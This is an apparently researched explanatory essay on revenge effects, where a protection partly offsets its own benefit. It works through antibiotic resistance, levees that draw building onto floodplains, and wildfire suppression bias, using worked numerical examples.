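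Singer and colleagues found a similar difference between drugs when they compared antibiotic use and resistance across 114 countries. Where quinolone use was 10% higher, the share of bacteria resistant to quinolones was about 5% higher. For sulfonamides and trimethoprim, the increase was less than 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Both results are consistent with the national programmes, although a comparison between countries cannot prove that use caused the resistance.

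If the world used 10% less of every class of antibiotic, an estimated 38,000 fewer people a year would die because of resistance. That is only 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease. Cutting the same amount from the drugs most strongly linked to resistance would prevent an estimated 110,000 deaths a year.

The theory does not yet fully explain resistance to quinolones. This resistance usually falls when a country prescribes fewer of these antibiotics. Yet when 60 volunteers took a five-day course of ciprofloxacin, a quinolone, resistance that had become dominant in their gut bacteria had mostly not receded after 70 days. Pennings calls this an apparent contradiction and does not resolve it.

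Resistance can also be reduced without cutting antibiotic use. In the early 1990s, nearly 20% of tuberculosis cases in New York City were resistant to several drugs. The city paid health workers to watch patients take their medicine every day, and improved infection control in hospitals, shelters and the jail on Rikers Island. Cases fell, and resistant cases fell faster than others. Many patients were getting more of the drugs than before because they now finished their treatment.

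### Deaths attributable to resistance

The main global estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it.

Attributable deaths are those that would not have occurred if every resistant infection had been an otherwise similar susceptible one. Associated deaths are those that would not have occurred if the people with resistant infections had not been infected at all, so they include the attributable deaths. A summary in The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) wrongly describes the 4.7 million associated deaths as "others", as if they were separate from the attributable deaths.

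According to the same article, the World Health Organization warned in November 2026 that resistance could cause about 39 million deaths by 2050. That is roughly 1.6 million a year, consistent with the GRAM forecast that attributable deaths will rise to 1.91 million in 2050. Much of the increase comes from ageing populations. Shetty (2026) reports in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* that poor access to clean water and sanitation makes the problem worse, so heavy antibiotic use isn't the only cause.

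All these figures depend on models, because many countries have little data. Only 36% of countries have a laboratory that can test all the bacteria and fungi that WHO monitors. The estimates may also be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) describes a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries. The study found that resistance accounted for a far larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had estimated.

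Resistance has become more common while deaths from infection have become rarer. Naghavi and colleagues calculated that the growing share of resistant infections added 675,000 associated deaths a year between 1990 and 2019. Over the same period, the falling death rate from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, removed about 3.1 million. Population growth and ageing made up most of the difference, and the total rose slightly. The rate of deaths attributable to resistance fell from 19.8 to 14.5 per 100,000 people between 1990 and 2021.

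### Deaths that antibiotics prevent

Bacterial infections were far more dangerous before antibiotics. In *Significance of Bacteremia Caused by Staphylococcus Aureus*, Skinner and Keefer (1941) reported that 82% of 122 patients with the bacterium in their blood died. *Staphylococcus aureus bacteraemia mortality*, a review of modern studies by Bai and colleagues (2022), found that about 27% of patients died within three months, even though many modern strains are resistant to several drugs. Intensive care and better surgery account for some of the improvement.

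National death rates are harder to interpret. *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States During the 20th Century* (Armstrong, Conn and Pinner, 1999) reports that deaths from infectious diseases fell from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 36 in 1980. More than half of that fall came before 1937, thanks to improvements such as cleaner water and better housing. But the decline then sped up from 2.8% to 8.2% a year, just as the first effective antibacterial drugs arrived.

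*Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2010) isolates the effect of sulfonamides by comparing diseases the drugs could treat with diseases they could not, such as tuberculosis. It estimates that between 1937 and 1943 the drugs cut pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32% and maternal deaths by 24 to 36%. Penicillin, which worked better, was not yet generally available.

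In *Silent revenge of the gypsy moth* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of Tenner's book, the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote, "So far we are ahead of the game." He was probably right, but his evidence was weak. He said tuberculosis had once killed 300,000 Americans a year and by then killed almost 2,000. The death rate in 1900 implies about half his starting figure, and much of the decline came before there were drugs for the disease.

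The GRAM estimate of attributable deaths fits neatly into the offset share. If all infections were still susceptible, antibiotics would prevent the deaths they prevent now plus the deaths attributable to resistance. So

offset share = attributable deaths ÷ (attributable deaths + deaths still prevented)

Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths that antibiotics still prevent. The offset share would be about 36% if they prevented only 2 million deaths a year, which seems much too low, and about 10% if they prevented 10 million. Even with the 2 million figure and twice the GRAM estimate of attributable deaths, the offset share would be 53%.

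For society, then, resistance has reduced the benefit of antibiotics but is far from reversing it. Most people who die because a drug has stopped working would also have died if nobody had invented the drug. Using the 4.71 million deaths associated with resistance, rather than the deaths attributable to it, would assume that resistant infections would not have happened without antibiotics, but people caught staphylococcal infections and pneumonia long before penicillin. Some resistant infections are probably additional to those people would have had anyway, so the attributable figure may understate the harm.

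If every antibiotic stopped working, the offset share would approach 100%, and most patients would be no better off than patients in the 1930s. Some could be worse off, because surgeons and cancer doctors now offer treatments that rely on antibiotics to control infection. Hospitals could stop offering the riskiest of these treatments, but that wouldn't protect patients treated before anyone noticed the drugs were failing.

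In many places, people still die because they cannot get antibiotics. The University of Oxford's *Economics Can Help Tackle the Global Challenge of Antimicrobial Resistance* attributes more deaths to this lack of access than to resistance. Naghavi and colleagues estimated that better care for severe infections, including better access to antibiotics, could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against one major group of resistant bacteria would prevent about 11 million. The first figure includes deaths from susceptible infections, so the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest that simply using fewer antibiotics everywhere could do more harm than good.

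### When treatment brings on an infection

In some patients, antibiotics cause the kind of harm they are supposed to prevent. The best-known example is infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (*C. difficile*), a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and sometimes death. In a healthy gut, other bacteria keep it from multiplying. An antibiotic taken for a chest infection, for example, kills many of these bacteria, while *C. difficile* survives as hardy spores. The spores then germinate, and the growing bacteria release toxins that damage the bowel.

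*Time interval of increased risk for Clostridium difficile infection after exposure to antibiotics* (Hensgens et al., 2012) found that the risk was seven to ten times as high during treatment and for a month afterwards. *Burden of Clostridium difficile Infection in the United States* (Lessa et al., 2015) estimated 453,000 infections and about 29,000 deaths in 2011, although not all of these followed antibiotic treatment.

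A patient with life-threatening pneumonia should still take the antibiotic, because the chance of dying without it is much higher than the chance of dying from *C. difficile*. The risk can outweigh the benefit when the expected benefit is small. For a cold, which a virus causes, the expected benefit is zero, so the offset share is undefined and any infection the drug causes is a net harm.

Surgeons give antibiotics around the time of an operation to prevent infection, and some continue them for days. *Association of Duration and Type of Surgical Prophylaxis With Antimicrobial-Associated Adverse Events* (Branch-Elliman et al., 2019) examined about 79,000 operations on American veterans. Patients given longer courses had no fewer wound infections, and those treated for three days or more had over three times the odds of *C. difficile* infection. The first dose is worth giving, but the extra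 days appear to cause more infections than they prevent. Surgeons may have given longer courses to sicker patients, which would exaggerate the harm.

The clearest reversal comes from treating women who have bacteria in their urine but no symptoms. Many women do, and doctors used to give them antibiotics in the hope of preventing a painful infection. *The Role of Asymptomatic Bacteriuria in Young Women With Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections* (Cai et al., 2012) reports a trial in which 673 such women were randomly assigned to antibiotics or no treatment. By the last follow-up, about a year later, 73% of the treated women had had another infection with symptoms, compared with 15% of the untreated women. The harmless bacteria had apparently been keeping out more dangerous strains.

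Reducing these harms can be easier than restoring susceptibility. After 2006, England's hospitals and doctors cut their use of quinolones and some other antibiotics, and *C. difficile* infections fell by about 80%. *Effects of control interventions on Clostridium difficile infection in England* (Dingle et al., 2017) found that nearly all the decline was in strains resistant to quinolones. The paper credited the cut in prescribing, because better hospital cleaning should have reduced the other strains too.

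Putting the missing bacteria back also works. In *Duodenal Infusion of Donor Feces for Recurrent Clostridium difficile*, van Nood and colleagues (2013) gave 16 patients bacteria from a healthy donor's stool. Thirteen recovered after one infusion, compared with four of the 13 patients on vancomycin, the standard antibiotic.

### The comparison with pesticides

People noticed resistance to insecticides before they noticed resistance to antibiotics. In 1914, the American entomologist A. L. Melander reported in his paper *Can Insects Become Resistant to Sprays?* that orchard pests in Washington State were surviving a sulphur spray that used to kill them.

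Farmers have a defence against resistance that doctors lack, because most insects mate, whereas bacteria simply divide. Growers of crops engineered to produce an insecticide often plant some ordinary crops nearby as a refuge where susceptible insects can survive. When a rare resistant insect mates with one of them, the offspring are often susceptible enough for the engineered crop to kill. A doctor can't deliberately leave part of an infection untreated to preserve susceptible bacteria, although avoiding unnecessary prescriptions helps them survive in the wider population.

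Indonesian rice farmers sprayed heavily against the brown planthopper in the 1970s and 1980s. The spraying killed the spiders that ate the insect, but many of the planthopper's eggs survived inside the rice stems, and outbreaks got worse in sprayed fields. In 1986 the government banned 57 insecticides for use on rice. Over the next few years, farmers used far less insecticide and rice yields continued to rise.

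## Levees: protection that draws people onto the floodplain

People respond to a levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the surrounding land, by building behind it. The levee effect is the increase in floodplain building that follows flood protection and makes the damage worse when the protection fails. This revenge effect comes from human behavior, unlike those of antibiotics and pesticides, which bacteria and insects undermine by evolving.

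Engineers design a levee to hold back floods up to a certain height, often that of the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year and about a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Once the levee is finished, the frequent floods stop. The land looks safe, so developers build on it, and some households drop their flood insurance. Eventually, usually after decades, the river rises above the design height or a neglected stretch of levee gives way, and the water reaches many more buildings than it would have before the levee was built.

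### Gilbert White and the rise in flood losses

The American geographer Gilbert White worked out much of this in the 1930s and early 1940s. In an interview in Reuss (1993), *Water Resources People and Issues*, he recalled going to Washington in 1934 to help a committee review flood-control proposals for the Mississippi Valley, and repeatedly wondering what effect the projects would have once construction began. He finished his dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, in 1942, and the University of Chicago had published it more widely by 1945. ASFPM's *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, a profile by an association of floodplain managers, quotes his best-known line, "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." White showed that flood-control works can increase damage, because people risk their money and lives on land they believe is protected.

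National figures seemed to support his view. Dunham (1959), in *Flood Control Via the Police Power*, reports that American flood losses between 1928 and 1951 were 38% higher than between 1903 and 1927, after adjusting for prices. The government had spent more than $4 billion on flood control since 1928.

However, the rise doesn't prove that the spending backfired. The country had more people and buildings in the later period, and losses might have risen further without the dams and levees. White distrusted the national totals because federal agencies collected damage figures in different ways. He preferred to look at what people had built on particular floodplains, and in the 1950s he led a team that did so. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, the team found that developers were building on floodplains even before work on the promised protection had begun.

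### Expected annual damage

Engineers compare flood risks using expected annual damage, which is the average yearly cost of flooding over a very long period. To calculate it, they multiply the yearly probability of each size of flood by the damage it would do, and add up the results:

expected annual damage = (probability₁ × damage₁) + (probability₂ × damage₂) + …

Suppose a town has a 10% chance each year of a small flood that does $10 million of damage, and a 1% chance of a large flood that does $50 million. Its expected annual damage is (0.10 × $10 million) + (0.01 × $50 million), or $1.5 million.

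The town builds a levee that stops the small floods but not the large ones. If nobody builds anything new, expected annual damage falls to $0.5 million, so the expected benefit is $1 million a year. If people add property behind the levee that is as easily damaged as what was already there, a large flood does proportionally more damage.

| Property behind the levee | Expected annual damage | Offset share | Cost of a large flood |
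|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $0.5 million | 0% | $50 million |
| Doubled | $1.0 million | 50% | $100 million |
| Tripled | $1.5 million | 100% | $150 million |
| Quadrupled | $2.0 million | 150% | $200 million |

If a levee prevents two-thirds of the expected flood damage, expected damage will exceed its level before the levee once property on the floodplain more than triples. With a taller levee that prevents nine-tenths of the damage, property would have to grow more than tenfold.

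Only the growth caused by the levee counts against it. If the town would have doubled in size anyway, expected annual damage without the levee would have been $3 million. Property would then have to exceed six times its original level for the levee to increase expected damage.

The last column of the table shows that any building that follows the levee raises the cost of a large flood, even while average damage is well below its old level. If the town had built the levee to limit the cost of its worst flood, the expected benefit would be zero and the offset share undefined, as it is for antibiotics given for a cold. Any extra building would be a net harm by that measure.

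The gap between average and worst-case damage matters because a town that can afford to lose $1 million every year may not be able to lose $100 million at once. Large floods also kill people, and they bankrupt households that could have absorbed a series of small losses. Private insurers struggle to cover them because thousands of customers file claims at the same time. This is one reason the US government became the main provider of flood insurance.

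New Orleans is the standard example. Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki (2026), in *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability*, cite the planning scholar Raymond Burby's argument that federal flood protection enabled extensive building in vulnerable parts of the city, which created the conditions for the destruction by Hurricane Katrina in 2005. But they point out that Burby's analysis was mainly qualitative. A full account would have to subtract the damage the levees prevented in earlier decades.

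The levee effect also lacks the natural limit that usually stops new traffic from making a motorway worse than before, because a new house behind a levee doesn't make neighbouring houses more likely to flood. In the example, the expected damage to each house stays at a third of its original level however many houses are built. People therefore have as much reason to move in after total damage has passed its original level as they had at the start.

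### How much building follows a levee

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe their *Nature Sustainability* study, one of the first to measure the levee effect across the United States, in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*. They combined records of thousands of levees with about 70 years of annual land-use maps. They counted years from each levee's construction so they could pool levees of different ages and compare the pace of urban growth before and after. Growth sped up by 62% in the protected floodplains and by 29% in the surrounding counties.

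The county figure is a rough estimate of what would have happened without the levees. Suppose a floodplain town was adding ten houses a year. It would then add 12.9 a year at the county's pace, or 16.2 at the pace of the protected floodplains. After 30 years, it would have about 99 extra houses because of the levee. If it started with 300 houses, it would have 786 instead of 687, or 14% more. Even a town that started with no houses would have only 26% more.

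An increase of that size is far below the tripling needed for a reversal in the earlier example, and would give an offset share of at most 13%. By this measure, new building has offset a little of the typical American levee's average benefit and made the worst flood somewhat more expensive.

The estimate could be too low, because Ding and colleagues measured the area of urban land and would miss a developer who replaced cottages with apartment blocks. It could also be too high, because officials may build levees where they already expect a town to grow, and some of the extra growth would then have happened anyway. The effect varied by place, with growth slowing in some counties after the levee was built and a stronger effect in the central and western states. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, compared protected and unprotected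 land in a few American cities and also found that levees were associated with more residential property at risk.

Levees elsewhere have attracted building too. Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees*, simulated the world's rivers with and without levees. They found that levees greatly reduce flooding, but that over the past four decades towns grew much faster behind them than on unprotected land. Population growth has largely offset the protection, so floods today, with levees, affect about as many people as they would have in earlier decades without them.

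That compares the present with the past, so it doesn't show that the offset share is close to 100%. The world's population would have grown without levees, and many of the additional people would have lived near rivers. People also have other reasons for settling on dangerous land. *Rapid urban growth in flood zones* reports that between 1985 and 2015 the area of settlements facing the highest flood hazard grew by 122%, compared with 85% for settlements overall. Flat land near water is convenient for housing, ports and roads, with or without a levee.

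### Higher water for the neighbours

A levee can also increase flood damage even if it attracts no new building. Without a levee, a swollen river spreads out over the floodplain. Embankments confine the same volume of water to a narrower space, so it rises higher.

In *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA* (2016), Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues modelled how the Sny Island levees, which protect 459 square kilometres of mostly agricultural land, affect flood risk. The levees raised flood levels by 1.2 to 1.5 metres on average and by up to 2.4 metres in places. The risk of damage was higher with the levees than without them for up to 31% of the homes and 22% of the commercial buildings behind them. Many of these buildings stand on higher ground at the edge of the floodplain. They would rarely have flooded without the levees, but water can reach them when the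 raised river overtops or breaks the levee.

UC Davis' article about the study, *Behind the Levee*, carries the subheading "Flood Risk Can Be Higher With Levees Than Without Them". The levees produced this reversal for up to a third of the district's homes, but across the district they prevent at least $51.1 million of damage a year, mainly to farms and some low-lying properties. The added damage to the buildings left worse off is $562,500 a year, which offsets about 1% of that benefit.

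Neither figure includes people outside the district. In the simulations, the levees added up to eight feet of water in the town of Hannibal, Missouri. This rearranging effect may be large. In *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, Bradt and Aldy (2023) used house sales to estimate how levees built by the US Army Corps of Engineers since 1990 affected home values. Protected homes gained about 3% in value, and homes exposed to the displaced water lost about 1%. Many more homes were in the second group, so their losses totaled $631 million, compared with gains of $862 million for the protected homes.

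If the levees were meant to make the area's homes safer, the losses to neighbours offset about 73% of the benefit. That figure depends on buyers judging flood risk correctly, but some evidence suggests they learn about it only after a recent flood. Bradt and Aldy also found that 30% of the projects they examined pushed flood risk into another county, which gives the protected county a strong incentive to want a levee because it doesn't bear that added risk.

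### A second channel for Niigata

Ishiwatari and colleagues studied a century of history on Japan's Shinano River. In 1924, the government completed a ten-kilometre channel, well upstream of the city of Niigata, that diverts the river's floodwater into the sea. The city then seemed safe, and in the 1930s and 1940s the prefecture filled in about 200 hectares of the riverbed and put schools, hospitals, offices and homes there. The river in the city centre narrowed from 800 metres to 273.

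The land reclaimed in 1933 and 1934 was worth about 15 times what it had cost to create. But the narrower river could carry only about a third as much water. Engineers had designed it for a flood the size of one recorded in 1925, and a much larger one would have overflowed into the new districts. In 1972, the national government finished another diversion channel to make up for the lost capacity. The channel cost 365 billion yen, or $2.4 billion, at 2015 prices.

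At the same prices, the reclamation had cost 223 billion yen and produced land worth 290 billion, a profit of 67 billion. Adding the cost of the second channel turns this into a loss of 298 billion yen. Ishiwatari and colleagues give a maximum loss of 12 trillion yen, but this appears to include 11.7 trillion yen of flood damage that the second channel prevented in 1978, 2004 and 2011. Because that damage never happened, the smaller figure is a better estimate of the net loss from the reclamation. Even that may be too high, because the second channel also reduced silting in the port and carried extra water from improved tributaries.

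The 1924 channel was still a great success despite the reclamation. Ishiwatari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that it averted 4.5 trillion yen in flood damage. That figure and the later cost may use different price levels, but the gap between them is so wide that this hardly matters. Building in the riverbed wasted a fairly small part of the channel's benefit. The planners of the 1930s could hardly have foreseen the later cost, since it came almost 50 years after the channel opened and conventional assessments look ahead only 20 to 50 years.

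### Dropping flood insurance

In *Levees*, Vinnakota and Ziff (2023) found that the number of American households with flood insurance fell by 20% after a levee was built. In total, households spent $1.9 billion less on premiums.

The decline came before any change in the rules. A new levee affects premiums only after the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) accredits it, which requires engineers to certify that it can withstand a 100-year flood. Accreditation should encourage people to buy insurance by lowering its price, but it should also discourage some from buying it, because homeowners with federally backed mortgages no longer have to have a policy. Vinnakota and Ziff found no further change after accreditation, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out or because many homeowners had been ignoring the requirement. Longenecker, however, argues that ending compulsory insurance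 leaves residents more vulnerable.

Giving up flood insurance can be a sensible response to a levee. If the risk to a house falls by two-thirds and the premium stays the same, the policy becomes worse value. Dropping it also doesn't increase the physical damage from a flood, whereas driving faster because a car has better brakes can make a crash worse. But the floods that a levee fails to stop are the rare, ruinous ones, when insurance is most useful. Vinnakota and Ziff cite interviews suggesting that homeowners consistently misunderstand the remaining risk, so at least some of the 20% probably thought they were safer than they were.

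### Whether building behind a levee is a benefit

If we count only flood damage, every new house behind a levee adds to the expected loss. Economists can reasonably reply that people also benefit from living and working there. If a levee turns a swamp into a thriving district, its residents may be much better off even if floods now cost more on average than they did when nobody lived there.

White largely agreed. He told Reuss that the aim should be to make the best use of floodplains rather than to prevent flood damage. A farmer may profit from planting a field that floods one year in ten, because the harvests in the other nine years more than cover the loss.

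Dunham set out the economics with three plots of land that differ only in their flood risk. A dry plot is worth 10 units. A plot where flooding is expected to cost the owner 3 units over time is worth 7. On a third plot, flooding would cost as much as any use of the land could earn, so the plot is worth nothing and stays empty. A levee that made the empty plot safe would add 10 units of value. If the levee cost 6, it would be worth building, even if a rare flood someday destroyed whatever stood there, as long as the expected loss was less than 4.

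Property owners may want a levee that costs more than it is worth if somebody else pays for it. Suppose the levee costs 12 units and the government pays. The owner gains 10 and will lobby for it, although the country loses 2. Compensating flood victims with taxpayers' money creates a similar problem, because owners then have little reason to consider the risk before they build.

The reply also tends to overstate the benefit of building on the floodplain. Most people who move in would otherwise have lived elsewhere, so the gain is only how much better the protected site is than the next best one. In the earlier example, quadrupling the property raises expected annual damage from $1.5 million to $2 million. The town gains if being behind the levee, instead of on a nearby hill, is worth more than the extra $0.5 million a year plus the levee's yearly cost. That could easily be true of a port,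 but it is less likely for a housing estate with plenty of dry land around it.

The Corps is supposed to build only projects whose benefits exceed their costs. The available evidence suggests that many levees fail this test. Bradt and Aldy found that most of the projects for which they could find construction costs had cost more than they added in home values and local tax revenue. Their estimate leaves out benefits to farms and businesses, and it misses much of the value of land that became fit for building because they compare repeat sales of the same homes. Including maintenance costs, which they also left out, would make the levees look worse.

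So a rise in flood damage is a reversal if the levee was meant to reduce damage, but may be a success if it was meant to open up land. The rise is easier to defend when the people who build on the floodplain know the risk and bear the cost. Nicholas Pinter, who led the Sny Island study, told UC Davis that levees make sense where the property they protect is concentrated, valuable and already there. Downtown Sacramento fits that description, but nearby Natomas was a largely undeveloped floodplain until after the levee, when developers put up billions of dollars' worth of buildings and left residents and taxpayers with the remaining risk.

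### What regulation changed

For a long time, American governments did little to stop people from building behind levees. The Flood Control Act of 1936 committed the federal government to flood protection wherever the benefits exceeded the costs, without requiring towns to keep the protected land clear. Dunham reports that fewer than five communities had laws regulating floodplain building in 1950 and more than 50 had them by 1958. That year, a conference of officials proposed that Washington pay for local flood protection only if states and towns controlled further building in the path of floods.

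In 1968, Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program, which maps flood hazards and is meant to discourage building in the most dangerous areas. Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect weakened over time and had reversed by the late 1970s. By then, urban growth no longer sped up more in newly protected floodplains than in the surrounding counties. They think regulation may be responsible.

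The timing fits, but there are other possible explanations. The Corps built fewer levees after the 1960s, and the later ones may have protected towns that had little room left to grow. The insurance programme also encouraged building in some places, since accrediting a levee takes the land behind it out of the official high-risk zone and makes it cheaper to build there. If regulation caused the change, it probably worked by restricting what people could build. Warnings seem to do less. *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) found that when American communities gave residents more information about flood hazards through websites and libraries, losses in metropolitan areas fell only slightly.

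In 2021, FEMA began basing flood insurance premiums on each property's risk, including the risk that remains behind a levee. People who buy the insurance now have a better idea of what it costs to live there, but many homeowners behind accredited levees still don't have to buy it.

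## Fire suppression: removing mild fires and keeping extreme ones

Firefighters put out nearly all mild wildfires, but the most intense ones keep burning until the weather changes, much as a levee stops small floods but not the largest. People who say that firefighting has made wildfires worse may be referring to either of two different mechanisms, fuel accumulation or suppression bias.

Fuel accumulation is the build-up of dead wood, needles and undergrowth on land that hasn't burned. In dry pine forests, small fires used to clear this material every few years. When crews put those fires out, the fuel stays, and a fire years later burns hotter and can climb through the young trees into the crowns of the old ones.

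Suppression bias is the shift towards extreme fires among those that still burn, which happens because crews put out the mild ones. It takes effect immediately and would occur even if fuel never built up. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) named the bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* and compared it to overprescribing antibiotics. Some people similarly worry that fixing small AI failures hides large ones.

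The comparison with antibiotics holds only in part, because resistant bacteria multiply after treatment and severe fires don't reproduce. Putting out a mild fire therefore leads to a severe one only if the fuel it would have burned makes a later fire worse.

### The 10 a.m. rule

At the start of the twentieth century, American foresters disagreed about whether to use fire or keep it out of the woods. The fires of August 1910 ended the argument. According to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*, the fires burned millions of acres and killed more than 90 people, 78 of them firefighters. Congress doubled the Forest Service's budget the following year.

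In 1935, the Forest Service ordered its crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. The rule covered remote land as well as valuable timber. Donovan (2005) explains that the Civilian Conservation Corps, a Depression-era jobs programme, had given the Forest Service so many workers that it began protecting land with little or no market value. According to the fire historian Stephen Pyne, quoted by the History News Network, the idea was that crews could prevent big fires by attacking every fire before it had time to grow. That reasoning makes sense for any single fire, but it leaves out the fuel that small fires had been removing.

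By mid-century, researchers had shown that many forests need fire. The National Park Service began letting some natural fires burn in 1968, according to Montana Free Press' *The Forest Service and fire*, and in 1972 the Forest Service adopted its first plan for managing fire in a wilderness area. The Forest Service abandoned the 10 a.m. rule in 1978, according to PBS, but crews kept putting out almost every fire.

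Kreider wrote in Civil Beat (2024) that 2% of fires escape suppression and account for about 98% of the burned area, but the paper by Kreider and colleagues gives the share of fires as 1%. The paper's figures come from Calkin and colleagues (2005). Their paper, *Forest Service Large Fire Area Burned and Suppression Expenditure Trends, 1970–2002*, found that fires of at least 300 acres (121 hectares) made up 1.1% of all Forest Service fires and burned 97.5% of the area, so 1% is the right figure. The share of fires ranged from 0.3% to 2.8% in individual years.

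### Five million simulated fires

Suppression bias is hard to measure in real forests because crews fight fires almost everywhere, which leaves hardly any land for comparison. Kreider and colleagues instead used a computer model with conditions typical of forests in western North America.

Each simulated fire starts on a random day in a 150-day season, with random winds and fuel moisture. Standard equations determine its speed and flame length, and the model uses flame length to estimate how many trees die. The model then replays the same fire with different amounts of firefighting. Under "maximum" suppression, crews arrive after an hour, and their chance of stopping the fire depends on its size and intensity. If the fire escapes, they can still slow it, but they have less effect the hotter it burns and almost none in extreme conditions. In other runs, crews arrive after two or four hours,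 or not at all.

Kreider and colleagues repeated this at 25 levels of dryness with fuel held constant, then at 25 levels of fuel with dryness held constant. Each range represented 240 years of change. At each level, they simulated 1,000 ignitions under five approaches to firefighting, with 40 repetitions, for a total of 5 million fires per range. No fire in the model affects a later one, so the estimate of suppression bias excludes fuel accumulation.

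Maximum suppression raised average severity by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and more than doubled the share of each fire that burned severely. Without firefighting, a drying climate would take 102 years to raise average severity by as much. In the runs that varied fuel, suppression raised average severity by 0.22 points, which matched the effect of 102 years of fuel accumulation. Over a human lifetime, suppression bias raises average severity more than either a drying climate or fuel accumulation does alone. The climate figure assumes very high greenhouse gas emissions, and slower drying would take longer to match the bias.

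Burned area also grew faster with firefighting. As the climate dried, it doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years with no suppression. But it started from a much lower level under suppression, and firefighting still reduced the total area burned.

The model assumes that crews fail against intense fires. That failure is well documented, but assuming it means the simulation estimates the size of the bias and doesn't test whether it exists. The size may also depend on a simplification, because the simulated fires never reach a lake, a road or a recently burned patch. Without suppression, the largest 1% of these fires burned only 4% of the total area, compared with 91% under maximum suppression. Large fires may dominate real landscapes even without firefighters. In a simulated Mediterranean landscape, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change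 Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) found that large fires, as the paper defines them, burned 82–85% of the area when nobody fought them.

Kreider and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, in which crews let mild fires spread and fight the more intense ones harder. This reduced the share of each fire that burned severely by about 15 to 17%. They concede that this approach will often be impractical or unsafe, particularly near houses.

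### When a higher average becomes a reversal

Suppose 100 hectares would burn each year if nobody fought the fires. Ninety would burn mildly, with a severity of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ten would burn severely, at 0.8. Crews prevent 90% of the mild burning and 10% of the severe burning.

| | Without crews | With crews |
|---|---|---|
| Burned mildly | 90 hectares | 9 hectares |
| Burned severely | 10 hectares | 9 hectares |
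| Average severity | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Without crews, the average is (90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) ÷ 100, or 0.26. With crews, it is (9 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.8) ÷ 18, or 0.50. The average nearly doubles even though less land burns severely and no hectare burns worse than it would have without crews.

If the purpose of firefighting is to limit severe burning, the expected benefit is one hectare a year, and suppression bias offsets none of it. The bias cannot by itself make firefighting increase severe burning, however high average severity rises, because it only describes which fires crews have removed.

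Firefighting increases severe burning if the fuel it leaves behind adds more than one hectare of severe burning a year. That is a small fraction of the 81 hectares a year that crews keep from burning mildly, where the fuel remains. If that fuel eventually causes just two of the 81 hectares to burn severely when they otherwise would not have, the policy has backfired. If it causes four to do so, 13 hectares a year will burn severely instead of ten, and the offset share will be 400%. If crews could stop half the severe burning, they would save five hectares a year, and the policy would backfire only if more than five of the spared hectares burned severely.

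Whether suppression counts as a revenge effect also depends on its purpose. For a timber company that wants to minimise the total area burned, suppression would reduce it from 100 hectares to 18, and fuel accumulation would have to add 82 hectares to cancel that benefit.

### Severe fire before and after

*High-severity burned area and proportion exceed historic conditions in Sierra Nevada, California* (Williams, Safford and colleagues, 2023) compares modern and historical severe burning in the Sierra Nevada and nearby ranges. It uses satellite images for 1984 to 2020, and historical records and models for the period before about 1850, when Native Americans still burned the land regularly.

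From 1984 to 2009, fires burned only about 14% as much land each year as before 1850, but about 29% of that land burned severely, compared with roughly 7% in the past. As in the example, average severity had risen while the severely burned area had fallen, to about 58% of its old level (0.14 × 29 ÷ 7). But between 2010 and 2020, total burning rose to 39% of the old level, and the severely burned area exceeded its pre-1850 average for the first time on record.

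The change is starker in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) examines the scars that mild fires leave in the rings of surviving trees there. Between 1508 and 1899, a fire scarred trees at a tenth or more of the sites about every three years. After that, 78 years passed without a significant fire. Since 1995, severe fires have destroyed the forest on about a quarter of the landscape, including 35 of the 110 sites with scarred trees.

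Wion and colleagues placed severe-fire patches of modern size at random on a map of the sites, and every arrangement hit at least one site. The scarred trees had survived for centuries, so severe fire on the modern scale almost certainly had not happened there in the previous 500 years. If severe fire continues at the recent rate, about half of the remaining dry conifer forest will be gone by 2055.

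Both groups compared the present with the past, not with a present in which nobody fought fires. The climate has warmed since then, and loggers have removed many of the large trees that survive fire best. Firefighting was also not the only thing that stopped the mild fires. In the Jemez Mountains, these had largely ended by 1900, five years before the founding of the Forest Service. Wion and colleagues blame firefighting, the loss of Indigenous burning, and livestock that ate the grass through which fires spread.

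Other researchers doubt that severe fire has become much more common. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* (2014) found no evidence that keeping fire out had greatly increased severe fire in ponderosa pine and mixed-conifer forests. *Average Stand Age from Forest Inventory Plots Does Not Describe Historical Fire Regimes* (2016) rejects the use of average tree ages to work out how these forests used to burn. The disagreement is smaller than it looks for the Sierra Nevada, where the 2014 paper found that severe fire was less common than in the past. The figures from Williams and colleagues imply the same for the years up to 2009.

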